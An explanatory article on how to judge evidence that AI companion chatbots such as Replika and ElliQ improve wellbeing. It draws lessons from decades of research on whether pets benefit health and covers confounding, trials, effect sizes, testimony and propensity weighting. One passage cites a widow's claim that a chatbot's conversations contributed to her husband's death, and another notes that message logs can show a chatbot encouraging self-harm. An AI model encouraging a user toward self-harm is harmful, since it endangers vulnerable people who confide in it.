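# Do AI companions improve wellbeing? Standards of evidence and the lesson of research on pets

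## What is claimed for AI companions, and how such a claim is tested

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for company, friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies, such as Replika and Character.AI, sell products for that purpose alone, but many people use a general assistant such as ChatGPT in the same way. Companies and many users say AI companions ease loneliness and improve wellbeing. Some researchers worry that users come to depend on the chatbots and spend less time with other people. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about the similar question of whether living with a pet makes people healthier, and their debate is a fair guide to which kinds of evidence are reliable.

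### Four different claims

Replika tells prospective users on its help pages to "Improve your overall mental well-being with your Replika!" and lists calming anxiety among the things the app can help with. The company is more guarded on its 2026 website, where it describes its approach as "research-informed", points to independent studies of loneliness, social support and wellbeing, and presents the app as a complement to human relationships. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School drew on his own experiments to argue in *Can AI make us less lonely?*, an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima, that the best companion apps "really do work". The wording can shift even within one announcement. The headline of the ResponseSource press release *AI companions reduce loneliness by fostering a sense of belonging and self-esteem* has no hedge, but the summary beneath it uses "may reduce".

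Claims like these combine several assertions that need different evidence. The most modest is that an AI companion relieves loneliness right away. Researchers test this by measuring momentary loneliness, which is how lonely a person feels at that moment, usually just before and just after a conversation. Lasting loneliness is how lonely a person generally feels over weeks or months. De Freitas's article moves from a week of daily use to a 15-minute session without distinguishing them, and a reader could easily take both as evidence of a lasting change. In a more careful later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) notes that the benefit recurred through the week but did not build up from one session to the next, and he calls the relief acute rather than durable.

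Better mental health is a larger claim again, since it concerns conditions such as depression and anxiety. Better physical health is larger still, and is mostly implied. De Freitas's newspaper article describes loneliness as a cause of depression and anxiety and links it to a higher risk of death among cancer patients, which implies that a chatbot that eases loneliness also protects physical health. The size of that benefit would be the companion's effect on loneliness multiplied by the effect of loneliness on health. If a companion lowered loneliness by a tenth of a standard deviation, and a full standard deviation of loneliness changed some health outcome by a tenth of a standard deviation, the companion would change the outcome by a hundredth of a standard deviation, and only if both links were causal.

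### Who uses them

De Freitas uses the term "AI companion" only for systems that respond with empathy, have no particular task and exist to support a long-term bond. That definition suits a study of the companion industry, but it leaves out most people who turn to AI for company.

The clearest figures come from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,028 UK adults. The sample matched the census on age, gender and race. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most used general-purpose AI for this (68%), and only 5% used a product made for companionship. The 5% is almost certainly a share of users rather than of all adults, because the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI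 Trends Report*, which presents the same survey, limits the breakdown by product to people who reported some companionship use. That would be under 2% of all adults, or about 33 people in the sample. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025), a scan of 110 companion platforms, also concluded that relationships with general-purpose tools dominate for now.

Other surveys give other numbers, largely because they ask other people other questions:

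- In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of US adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots. A third of that group considered the bot a friend.
- Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries and found that 33% had used AI as a companion, according to Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.
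- A 2025 survey of US teenagers that De Freitas cites put the share who had tried an AI companion at least once at 72%, and the share who used one daily at 13%.

Turning to AI for comfort looks much less common when measured by messages instead of people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. A third of adults can occasionally turn to AI for comfort even if nearly all messages are about other things, such as work, recipes and homework. Companies' own user totals also need careful reading. Replika reports more than 42 million users while De Freitas gives 2.5 million, probably because the first figure counts everyone who ever signed up and the second counts only those who still use the app.

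The UK figures may be too low, since the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) describes a rising trend. But for judging the evidence, how users are divided among products matters more than their total number. Devoted Replika users are a small minority, and the results of a study of them may not apply to someone who tells ChatGPT about a bad day.

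### The missing comparison

Every causal claim about companions rests on a comparison that nobody can observe: how would the same people have fared without one? Suppose a survey finds that users average 20 points on a loneliness scale and non-users 17. It is tempting to conclude that companions add 3 points of loneliness. But what matters is the score those same users would have had without the companion. If it is 21, the companion lowered their loneliness by a point, and they would have been 4 points lonelier than non-users anyway. If it is 18, the companion made them 2 points worse. In general:

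observed gap = effect of the companion on its users + gap that would have existed anyway

The survey measures only the left-hand side of the equation. Both explanations fit that figure exactly (3 = −1 + 4 and 3 = 2 + 1), and a larger sample would only measure the 3 more precisely.

Confounding can produce a gap in wellbeing between people with and without a companion even if the companion has no effect. It occurs when some other difference between the groups, such as income, affects both who has a companion and how well they are. Age is a likely confounder in studies of chatbots. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, the odds of companionship use fell by about 2% with each year of age, so they were roughly 45% lower for someone thirty years older. If young adults are lonelier than their parents for unrelated reasons, a simple comparison of users and non-users will make chatbots appear to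 cause loneliness. Researchers can adjust statistically for age because they can measure it, but they cannot adjust for something they didn't ask about, such as a recent break-up.

Another source is reverse causation, in which the outcome drives the supposed cause. In Gallup's survey, the young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the rest. Gault reports that Gallup's researchers warned they could not tell whether loneliness had led people to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both. Research on pets has the same problem. In Scientific American's *Are Pets Good for Health?*, Kerri Rodriguez, who directs the Human-Animal Bond Lab at the University of Arizona, gives the example of a study in which cat owners are more often depressed. Owning a cat might cause depression, or people who are already depressed might be more likely to get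 a cat.

Comparing people with their earlier selves avoids some of this but introduces a different error. People tend to download a companion app, or adopt a dog, when they feel worse than usual, and many would have felt better a month later even without the app or the dog.

### What a randomised trial adds

Randomisation deals with the gap. If researchers assign the companion by coin toss, income, age, temperament and recent break-ups will be similar in both groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The group without the companion then stands in for the missing score. Researchers do not have to know what the confounders are, which is the main reason a trial can settle questions that a survey cannot.

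What a trial tests depends on what the comparison group does. A waitlist control is a comparison group that gets nothing until the study ends. It accounts for changes that come with time, including recovery that would have happened anyway, but not for hope, novelty, the attention of researchers, or the wish to give a pleasing answer, because participants know whether they have been chatting or waiting. People on a waitlist may also put off other remedies or feel a little disappointed, and either would make the treatment look more effective than it is.

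An active control group does something else that takes similar time and has similar appeal, such as journaling or texting a person. This makes the groups closer to equal in how much they hope to benefit and how much attention they receive. The trial then tests whether a companion helps more than another use of the same time, so a chatbot that does help may show no advantage if journaling also helps. A null result against an active control is therefore weaker evidence that the chatbot is useless than it seems, while a positive result is much stronger evidence of benefit than one against a waitlist. In some trials, such as the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, everyone talks to a chatbot and only its manner differs. These trials isolate the effect of a warmer manner but cannot, on their own, show whether having a chatbot is better than having none.

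Attrition, the loss of participants before a study ends, can bias the results even when people were assigned to groups at random. If an app makes half of its 100 users 2 points happier and the other half 2 points less happy, its average effect is zero. But if half of the less happy users quit, the 75 who remain show an average gain of about 0.7 points, and the app wrongly appears to help. Careful researchers report the losses in each group separately and analyse everyone according to the group they started in, following up those who quit where possible.

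Pre-registration is a public record of the outcomes and analyses researchers plan, made before they see the data. It guards against choosing which outcome to report after seeing the results. At the usual threshold for significance, a treatment with no effect has a one in twenty chance of appearing to work on any single outcome. With four unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one is significant is about 19%, and with sixteen (four outcomes at four dates, say) it is about 56%. A team that can choose its outcome afterwards will usually find something to report, often in good faith.

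### The questionnaires

Trials and surveys in this field draw on a small stock of standard questionnaires. Kirk and colleagues used all four of the following.

| Questionnaire | What people report | Range |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA loneliness scale, eight-item version | How often they feel, for example, left out or short of companionship | 8 to 32; higher is lonelier |
| WHO-5 wellbeing index | How much of the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in life | 0 to 100; higher is better |
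| Lubben social network scale, six-item version | How many relatives and friends they hear from, can confide in and could call on for help | 0 to 30; higher is a larger network |
| Short depression and anxiety screen (PHQ-4, or PHQ-GAD-4) | How often in the past two weeks they had low mood, loss of interest, nervousness or worry they could not control | 0 to 12; higher is worse |

The UCLA scale measures feelings of loneliness, while the Lubben scale measures social contacts. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening might feel less lonely while their circle of friends shrinks, and only a study that uses both scales would detect this. The depression and anxiety questions screen for people who may need to see a clinician, so a lower score does not amount to recovery from an illness.

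The questionnaires also overlap. When Kirk and colleagues analysed the 23 questions together, they found two clusters of answers, which they called emotional health and social health. Improvement on three of the scales at once is therefore weaker evidence than three independent improvements would be. Studies usually measure momentary loneliness with a single rating, often from 0 to 100. This is convenient when a study lasts minutes, but the rating can't be converted into points on the UCLA scale.

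### How large an effect, and how many people

To compare results across such different scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The result is an effect size, written *d*. If loneliness scores have an SD of 5 points and the companion group's average ends 2 points lower, *d* is 0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the companion group is then less lonely than about 66% of the other group. At *d* = 0.1 the figure is 54%, close to the 50% expected if the groups did not differ. By convention 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, though a small effect on many millions of people could still matter.

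The newspaper *To Vima* reported that loneliness fell by 16 percentage points over a week of companion use. The size of that effect depends on how much individual ratings vary. If their standard deviation (SD) is 20 points, the fall is 0.8 SD, a large effect. If the SD is 32 points, the fall is 0.5 SD.

Effect size also dictates how many people a trial needs. With *n* people in each of two groups, the difference between their averages has a margin of chance error (the standard error) of √(2/*n*), counted in SDs. To pass the usual significance threshold the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. To pass it in 80% of repeated trials, which researchers call 80% power, the true effect has to be larger than that by a further 0.84 standard errors, or 2.8 in all. Setting *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives about 15.7/*d*², which people round to a rule of thumb:

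people per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.4 therefore takes 100 people per group, an effect of 0.2 takes 400, and an effect of 0.1 takes 1,600, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed. If a fifth of participants are likely to drop out, researchers must recruit 2,000 per group to end with 1,600. They need about half as many people if they measure everyone at the start and adjust for those scores, provided that starting and final scores correlate at 0.7.

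Small trials often miss small effects, and they exaggerate the ones they detect. If the true effect is 0.1 standard deviations, a trial with 50 people per group has a standard error of 0.2, so only an observed difference of about 0.39 or more can be statistically significant. Any significant positive result will therefore overstate the true effect at least about fourfold. For this reason alone, a literature of small trials with significant results can look strong and consistent. When a study of 100 people reports a striking benefit, it is sensible to ask first how many similar studies found nothing.

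### The pet effect as a precedent

The pet effect is the hypothesis that living with a pet makes people healthier, happier or longer-lived. In 2015 Steven Feldman, president of the industry-funded Human Animal Bond Research Institute, listed owning a pet with quitting smoking and going to the gym as things everybody should do, according to Scientific American.

In *The Impact of Pets on Human Health and Psychological Well-Being* (2011), the psychologist Hal Herzog reviewed the research behind such statements. He observed that heavy media coverage had made the benefits common knowledge, while the studies themselves disagreed. Some found that owners did better, some that they did no better, and some that they did worse. He concluded that a generalised pet effect was "at present not a fact but an unsubstantiated hypothesis". He did not say that the effect was false, and the word "generalised"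 leaves room for benefits to particular people, such as veterans with trained service dogs. In the article that Scientific American republished from the magazine Undark, he said that his late cat Tilly had absolutely improved the quality of his life, but not his health.

Research on pets is a useful comparison because it faces the same obstacle as research on AI companions. People who choose a pet or an AI companion already differ from other people before they get it, and they then grow fond of it and speak warmly of it. When De Freitas set out the features that make people attach to things, he described both pets and AI companions as responsive, available, non-judgmental and likely to prompt people to care for them. He described only AI companions as seeming to understand and affirm what a person feels. Pet research also began several decades earlier, so researchers have had time to retest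 early findings.

Several differences limit the comparison between pets and chatbots, and they do not all favour the same one. Walking a dog could improve its owner's heart health even without an emotional bond, and a chatbot cannot improve physical health in this way. A pet also brings vets' bills, allergies and family quarrels, most of which a chatbot's user avoids. But a chatbot can talk, so it can give good or bad advice, help its user rehearse a difficult conversation, or agree with someone who is mistaken, and experience with pets offers little guidance on these effects.

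A chatbot's maker can also alter it overnight. Dogs today are much the same as those researchers studied in 1991, but Replika rebuilt its whole platform in 2026, so a trial of the earlier version was, strictly speaking, a trial of a different product. The commercial incentive also differs from that of dog breeding. De Freitas points out that companion apps typically earn money from engagement, which gives companies a reason to design them to increase the time users spend on them, whether or not users benefit.

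AI researchers have an advantage in method. "You can't randomize people to pet ownership," Rodriguez says in the article that Scientific American republished, and the nearest approach is a waitlist for service animals. Randomising people to a chatbot is easier. Kirk and colleagues assigned about 2,000 people to different versions of one. In a deactivation experiment, existing users stop using a technology for a time, and Zhao and colleagues ran one with 625 ChatGPT users. Software can also log every message, so researchers need not rely on people's memory of how much they used a chatbot.

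This advantage has limits. A volunteer who talks to an assigned chatbot for ten minutes each weekday has not chosen a companion, and may feel far less attached to it than someone who has. Some people in control groups also use chatbots on their own, now that general assistants are easy to reach on most phones. If a third of the control group turned to ChatGPT for company and benefited as much as the treated group, a true effect of 0.3 SD would be measured as 0.2, and by the 16/*d*² rule the trial would need 400 people per group instead of about 180.

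## What pet owners and chatbot users say about themselves

Most pet owners say that their pets do them good, and many people who talk to a chatbot for company say the same about it. In a 2021 survey by the industry-funded Human Animal Bond Research Institute, nearly nine in ten owners said that their pets benefited their mental health. *The Fuzzy Science on Whether Fido Is Actually Good for You*, an article in Undark, quotes the institute's president, Steven Feldman, as saying, "I kind of think pet owners might be on to something."

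They might be, but some of the nine in ten may have been repeating what they had heard about the research. *Variability in Human-Animal Interaction Research* (Rodriguez, Herzog and Gee, 2021) cites a 2016 survey from the same institute in which 71% of owners already knew of research showing that pets improve health.

### Praise without better scores

Clements, Valentin and colleagues (2021), in *Companion Animal Type and Level of Engagement Matter*, collected opinions and wellbeing scores from the same people. They surveyed 1,199 adults, 1,005 of whom had a pet, between June and November 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Owners overwhelmingly rated their animals as good for their wellbeing, and fewer than 2% reported any negative effect. The survey also asked in what ways, if any, their animals had influenced their mental wellbeing. In 757 written answers and 25 interviews, owners described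 company in an empty house, a reason to keep to a routine, and something to cuddle when contact with other people was restricted. Answers about fish were less favourable because, as one respondent put it, it is "hard to hug a fish".

The questionnaires showed no such benefit. The researchers tried to predict each person's depression, anxiety, stress, wellbeing and loneliness. Demographics explained 7% to 13% of the variation, and social life and habits explained about 3% more. Adding information about pets did not significantly improve any of the five predictions. People who spent more time than average petting their dogs had lower wellbeing, possibly because isolated people turned to their dogs more.

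The owners may still have been right. Only about 150 respondents had no pet, so the survey could easily have missed a benefit smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation. If lonelier people were more likely to get a pet, that could also have hidden a real benefit. But the owners' praise was nearly unanimous, while their scores did not detectably differ from those of people without pets, so high approval of a chatbot is weak evidence that its users are better off.

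### Thirty students and Replika

The most striking testimony about an AI companion comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,006 adult students who used Replika in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. Replika then combined a language model with scripts that clinical psychologists had helped write, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. The researchers emailed people from a list of the app's users, accepted only those who had used it for more than a month, and gave each participant a $20 gift card.

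Thirty students, or 3%, said that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. They volunteered this in reply to open questions about their lives and the app, and the researchers found it when sorting the answers by theme. One student was almost certain that Replika had at least once been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

The students brought this up without being asked, which makes their accounts more credible than a ticked box would be. It also makes the 3% hard to interpret, because other students may have had the same experience and not mentioned it. Nobody knows how many of the 1,006 had been close to suicide while using the app, so we can't work out how often it helped. Students it failed to help may have died before the survey. According to the paper's abstract, Replika halted the thirty students' suicidal thoughts, which is a different outcome from preventing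 an attempt. The app also referred anyone who typed certain words about suicide to services such as a crisis line, so some of the credit may belong to those services.

Maples and colleagues had no comparison group. They acknowledge selection bias and say the positive findings need further study before anyone draws conclusions about whether such apps work, though they use the less cautious phrase "suicide mitigation" in their title. The other answers were more mixed. About half of the students described Replika as a friend or companion, but 37% reported no positive outcome, even though everyone in the sample had used the app for over a month.

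### How a robot came to cut loneliness by 95%

ElliQ is a talking tabletop robot for older people, made by Intuition Robotics. New York State's Office for the Aging gives it to residents for free and announced in August 2023 that it had reduced loneliness by 95%. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), which has co-authors from the company, reports that the figure came from 107 people who had had the robot for at least 30 days. Intuition Robotics repeated the figure in *In the news* (2024), asked "What does that mean exactly?", and answered with statistics on how often people used the robot.

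It almost certainly means that 95% of respondents said they felt less lonely, not that loneliness fell by 95%. If 100 people start at 40 points on the 20-item UCLA loneliness scale, and 95 of them drop to 38 while the other five stay at 40, the average score falls by about 5%.

A larger survey by the company, which overlapped with New York's, shows more clearly what users were asked. It used a short questionnaire, the CoBot-I-7, in which people say how far they agree that they feel less lonely with the robot. The company approached 278 users and 173 replied. Broadbent and colleagues report that 80% agreed or strongly agreed. Andruszkiewicz (2023) wrote in *The Results Are In*, a post on the company's blog, that ElliQ "reduced loneliness for 95.9% of respondents" in the same survey. The company probably got the higher figure by also counting a weaker answer. The share reporting a better quality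 of life rises in the same way, from 74% to 90%, when "somewhat better" is included.

Several features of the survey encouraged favourable answers. Respondents only had to agree with a statement that already named the benefit. The robot itself presented the questions, so people were in effect telling a companion what they thought of it. Anyone who gave up on ElliQ in the first 30 days never saw the survey, and those who replied had used the robot on more days than those who did not. If none of the 105 people who didn't reply felt less lonely, the figure would fall from 80% of respondents to 50% of everyone approached. If all of them did, it would be about 87%. Researchers can sometimes reach the people who gave up. *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* compares those who kept a robot with those who returned it.

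Elizabeth Broadbent, a health psychologist at the University of Auckland, told Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*, that ElliQ's maker had mostly run the study itself and that the next step would be a randomised trial. Demaitre's article also mentions "randomized controls", but the published paper describes no control group.

In Gallup's November 2026 survey of young people, users gave less positive answers when asked to rate the quality of their AI companionship. Gault reports that in most countries a medium rating was more common than a high or a low one. Almost half of the Australian users gave a high rating, compared with 12% of the Polish users. The chatbots probably differ much less between the two countries than the ratings do, so the ratings may partly reflect what people expect of a chatbot or how readily they give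 high marks.

### What users are in a position to know

Even asking every user a neutral question would not show how they would have fared without the companion. Fortune (2023) interviewed a New York widow whose husband of 65 years had died the previous November. She wondered whether she "could have made it" without her ElliQ robot. About ten months had passed since his death, and grief often eases somewhat in that time. She may be right about the robot, but no one can know how those months would have gone without it.

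The same goes for people who download an app at a low point. In *Assessing the Topics and Motivating Factors Behind Human-Social Chatbot Interactions*, about a quarter of 59 Replika users said they had turned to the app because of loneliness. One user, a 22-year-old man, had been alone in a hospital. His loneliness would probably have eased once he went home, with or without Replika, but he could sincerely have credited the app.

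People judge immediate effects more reliably than long-term ones. Someone who has had dozens of bad evenings, some with a chatbot conversation and some without, can roughly compare the two. Wishful thinking can still bias that comparison, but it is much better evidence than a single year of use with nothing to compare it to. A user's report that the chatbot calms them down therefore deserves more trust than a report that it has made them a less lonely person.

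Six in ten of Gallup's respondents say they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely, and those who cope this way find it about as helpful as others find spending time with someone in person. Both may well help for half an hour, but the ratings can't show whether either leaves people less lonely a year later.

### What the questionnaires may miss

A more serious version of Feldman's remark is that owners notice something real that the questionnaires do not measure. Herzog partly agrees. His cat Tilly watched television with him in the evenings and curled up on a rocking chair while he worked. He credited her with improving his life but not his health, and told Undark that benefits of this kind are hard to capture in surveys.

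Some evidence supports this view. Rodriguez and colleagues describe an evaluation of the 20-item UCLA loneliness scale in which only six items seemed likely to change when someone gets a pet. If a pet changes only those six, the total score changes 30% as much as it would if all twenty changed equally. Halving an effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, so a study would need about eleven times as many people to detect this smaller change. Clements and colleagues also point out that their questionnaires covered the previous two weeks, so they could not detect relief that lasted only while a cat was on someone's lap.

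Averages can also hide benefits. Megan Mueller, who studies human-animal interaction at Tufts University, told Undark that mixed results do not make anyone's experience wrong, because the effect "is different for different people". If pets help half of their owners and burden the other half equally, the average effect is zero, but half of the owners would still be right to say that their pets help them.

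These are good reasons to improve the measurements, but not to replace them with approval ratings. Clements and colleagues used several loneliness scales, and pet ownership made no difference on any of them, so the choice of scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Supporters of the argument can also use it to excuse any null result unless they say in advance which benefit the scales miss. That benefit has to be more specific than "quality of life" to be testable, such as feeling calmer within ten minutes or having a reason to get up.

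### Testimony of harm, and what testimony is good for

Accounts of harm have the same weakness. Maples and colleagues cite a 2023 newspaper report in which a widow said that her husband would still be alive if he had not had conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. Like the student who credited Replika with saving their life, she is making a claim about what would have happened without the chatbot. Message logs can strengthen such an account, for example by showing that a chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves. A well-documented case is enough to show that this kind of harm can occur, but it does not show how often it does.

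Surveys of current users are a poor way to find out whether a companion app does harm, because people it has hurt may have deleted it. One student in the Replika survey felt "dependent" on the app for mental health. Researchers usually use "dependence" to mean use that a person struggles to control and that harms or displaces other parts of life, and a single remark can't show whether this student's use fit that definition. Among the students who did not mention suicide, 23% said that Replika had stimulated their relationships with people and 8% said that it had displaced them. The other 69% reported neither, so the true balance between stimulation and displacement could be quite different.

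Testimony is still the best way to find rare harms. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000. A study of 1,000 people would have about a 10% chance of including a case. Among Replika's 2.5 million users (De Freitas's figure), 250 would be harmed. Some of them or their families would probably report the harm, and researchers would then know what to look for.

Users' accounts can also suggest how a companion helps, and therefore what to measure. When the New York widow fell in her television room, ElliQ heard her call and dialled a neighbour, a benefit that no loneliness scale would measure. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, a trial among older people in Japan, includes comments from users of a robot called BOCCO. An 84-year-old man said its greetings at set times gave his days a good rhythm. A woman of the same age introduced it to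 her friends, and it gave them something to talk about. If her experience is common, a companion could increase contact with other people instead of replacing it. Researchers could check this by counting visits and calls.

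## Comparing people who have a companion with people who do not

The simplest way to test whether pets are good for health is to compare people who have one with people who do not. Friedmann, Katcher and colleagues (1980) reported the most famous result of this kind in *Animal Companions and One-Year Survival of Patients After Discharge*. They interviewed white patients who entered the coronary units of a large university hospital between August 1975 and March 1977 with a heart attack or angina (chest pain from a poor blood supply to the heart). A year later, they found out what had happened to 92 of them. Three of the 53 pet owners had died (6%), compared with 11 of the 39 patients without pets (28%).

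Later papers sometimes misreport this result. *Exploring the differences between pet and non-pet owners* (Saunders, Parast and colleagues, 2017) gives 6% and 28% as the death rates of people with and without dogs, but those are the rates for people with and without pets of any kind. Of the 43 dog owners in the original study, 3 died (7%), compared with 11 of the 49 people without a dog (22%).

The ten pet owners without dogs all survived, which Friedmann and colleagues took as a sign that dog walking did not explain pet owners' better survival, but ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion. The paper reports the difference between these ten and the patients without pets as statistically significant (p < 0.05), but an exact test on the published counts gives p = 0.058. The main result was also fragile, since it would not have been significant if seven pet owners had died instead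 of three.

Pet ownership was also just one item in a long questionnaire about the patients' social lives. The researchers had expected companionship in general to protect people, but married patients and socially active patients survived no more often than the rest. Since the items most relevant to their theory did not predict survival, the unexpected link with pet ownership could plausibly be due to chance.

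Friedmann and colleagues checked whether the pet owners had been less ill. They found almost no correlation (0.035) between owning a pet and the severity of a patient's heart disease. But owners could differ in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledged that the effect "may not depend on the pets" and might reflect differences in personality or social circumstances.

Wright and Moore (1982) argued in *Comments on "Animal Companions and One-Year Survival of Patients After Discharge"* that the link between pets and survival was spurious. The original paper had predicted survival from eight facts about each patient, including age, severity of disease, mood and recent changes of residence. Pet ownership carried the least weight of the eight. Friedmann and Katcher replied that the popular press had exaggerated their findings, but they maintained that pets had an independent effect. They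 also noted that older patients were less likely to own a pet and less likely to survive.

### Two attempts to repeat the result

Friedmann and Thomas (1995), in *Pet ownership, social support, and one-year survival after acute myocardial infarction*, followed 369 people who had irregular heartbeats without symptoms after a heart attack. Only one of the 87 dog owners died within a year (1%), compared with 19 of the 282 people without a dog (7%). Friedmann and Thomas presented this as a successful replication of the 1980 result, but that result was about pets in general, and the survival of people with pets other than dogs had been part of the argument. In the new study, the significant result was for dog ownership, while the link between survival and owning any pet fell short of the usual threshold (p = 0.085).

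*Survival following an acute coronary syndrome* (Parker et al., 2010) found the opposite among 424 cardiac patients in Australia. After adjustment for medical and psychological differences, pet owners were more likely than other patients to die or return to hospital within a year. When dog and cat owners were analysed separately, the extra risk was statistically significant for cat owners.

Cats probably seem good for heart patients in one country and bad for them in another because small studies produce erratic results and different people own pets in different places. For example, patients who are too unwell to walk a dog might choose a cat, which would make cats appear dangerous.

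### How pet owners differ from other people

Saunders and colleagues, most of whom worked at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, measured the differences between pet owners and people without pets. They used a representative 2003 telephone survey of California that asked 42,044 adults about cats and dogs.

| | No cat or dog | Dog owners | Cat owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own their home | 48% | 73% | 65% |
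| Live in a house | 58% | 84% | 75% |
| White | 38% | 72% | 79% |
| Married | 60% | 67% | 63% |
| Have asthma | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| Average self-rated health (1 = poor, 5 = excellent) | 3.41 | 3.64 | 3.65 |

Dog and cat owners rated their health almost a quarter of a point higher than people without either animal. This difference may not be a benefit of pets, because home ownership, income and race are all related to health in the United States for reasons that have nothing to do with animals.

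To test how much these differences mattered, the researchers used people's characteristics to predict their odds of having a dog. Each extra point of self-rated health went with 20% higher odds. Once the researchers accounted for housing, income, race, age and similar characteristics, as well as asthma and weight, the odds barely changed with health (an odds ratio of 0.99, where 1 means no relationship). Healthier Californians were more likely to have dogs largely because they were more likely to live in the kinds of homes and households where people keep dogs.

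### Making the groups comparable

Much the same team then studied the health of over 5,000 children in the California survey. Parents had rated their child's general health and answered questions about weight, exercise, attention deficit disorder, and any worries about the child's mood, behaviour or learning. NAAEE's *Propensity-score-weighted population-based study of the health benefits of dogs and cats*, a summary of the study by an association of environmental educators, reports that children who lived with a dog or cat tended to be healthier. At first sight, this suggests that the pets helped.

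The RAND researchers, led by Jeremy Miles, then applied propensity weighting. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a family has a pet, given what the survey recorded about that family. Researchers use these scores to weight the children without pets so that, as a group, they resemble the children with pets.

Suppose that 100 children live in homes their parents own and 100 live in rented homes. In the owned homes 60 children have a pet, and in the rented homes 20 do. Suppose also that 90% of the children in owned homes are healthy, that 70% of those in rented homes are, and that pets make no difference. Then 68 of the 80 children with pets are healthy (85%), compared with 92 of the 120 without pets (77%). Pets appear to raise the share of children who are healthy by 8 percentage points.

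To correct this, the researchers give each child without a pet a weight equal to the odds of having one:

weight = *p* / (1 − *p*)

In the owned homes *p* is 0.6, so each petless child counts as 1.5 children, and the 40 of them count as 60. In the rented homes *p* is 0.2, so each petless child counts as a quarter of a child, and the 80 of them count as 20. The petless group now has the same mix of homes as the group with pets, with 60 children in owned homes and 20 in rented ones. The share of petless children who are healthy becomes (0.9 × 60 + 0.7 × 20) / 80, or 85%, so the apparent benefit of having a pet disappears.

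Real families differ in many ways at once, so researchers need a statistical model to estimate *p*. Saunders and colleagues recommend boosted regression, which can find complicated patterns without the researcher having to specify them in advance. Because the model may still be wrong, the RAND team added a "double robust" adjustment. After weighting the children, they also ran a regression that predicted each child's health from both the pet and the family's circumstances. The combined estimate is sound if either the model of who has pets or the model of what makes children healthy is right. It fails if both are wrong, or if something important is missing from the survey.

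After these adjustments, the apparent benefits shrank and were no longer statistically significant. Layla Parast, a RAND statistician and co-author, said that "everyone on the research team was surprised" (quoted in MinnPost, *Children raised with a cat or dog have no health advantages*, 2017).

The study does not rule out that pets benefit children. In the interview *No Clear Health Benefits of Dogs and Cats for Children*, the researchers said they did not know how long each family had owned its pet. A child who had grown up with a dog counted the same as one whose kitten had arrived the week before, which would dilute any benefit that takes years to develop. Choosing what to adjust for is also difficult. Saunders and colleagues point out that an inactive person might avoid getting a dog, or might be inactive because they have no dog. Adjusting for activity is right in the first case, but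 in the second it removes part of the benefit researchers are trying to measure.

Adjustment doesn't always remove the whole difference. Saunders and colleagues describe a German study by Headey and Grabka in which pet owners made fewer visits to the doctor than non-owners. Matching owners to similar non-owners on 11 characteristics reduced the gap from 0.44 visits to 0.28. The remaining gap may be an effect of pets or of differences that the matching did not include.

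### Do dog owners live longer?

The strongest evidence for a pet effect concerns dogs and death rates. *Factors of pet ownership associated with human health* (Marti, Hediger and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, in which dog owners had 24% lower mortality than other people. A review, *Pet Ownership and the Risk of Arterial Hypertension and Cardiovascular Disease*, cites death rates that were 21% lower among dog owners than non-owners after a heart attack, and 18% lower after a stroke.

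Other researchers have disputed the general figure. *Who Is Rescuing Whom?*, an article on a nutrition website, reports that owners tend to be younger, richer, better educated and more often married, and that their advantage stops being significant once researchers adjust for these differences. *A modest protective association between pet ownership and cardiovascular diseases* (Yeh, Lei and colleagues, 2019) pooled only results already adjusted for such differences. Across six studies, the odds of dying were practically the same for pet owners and other people (an odds ratio of 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.08).

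The studies behind that average disagree. In a Swedish national register of over 3.4 million people, dog owners who lived alone died at 0.67 times the rate of people who lived alone without a dog. In larger households the ratio was 0.89. The ratio was 1.03 in pooled English surveys and 1.00 in a Norwegian study, so neither found any advantage. It was 0.87 in the Swedish twin registry, but that study had far fewer dog owners, and its result was compatible with anything from a substantial benefit to slight harm. The Swedish national register included too many people for chance to explain differences as large as the ones it found, but confounding still could, because a larger sample does not remove it.

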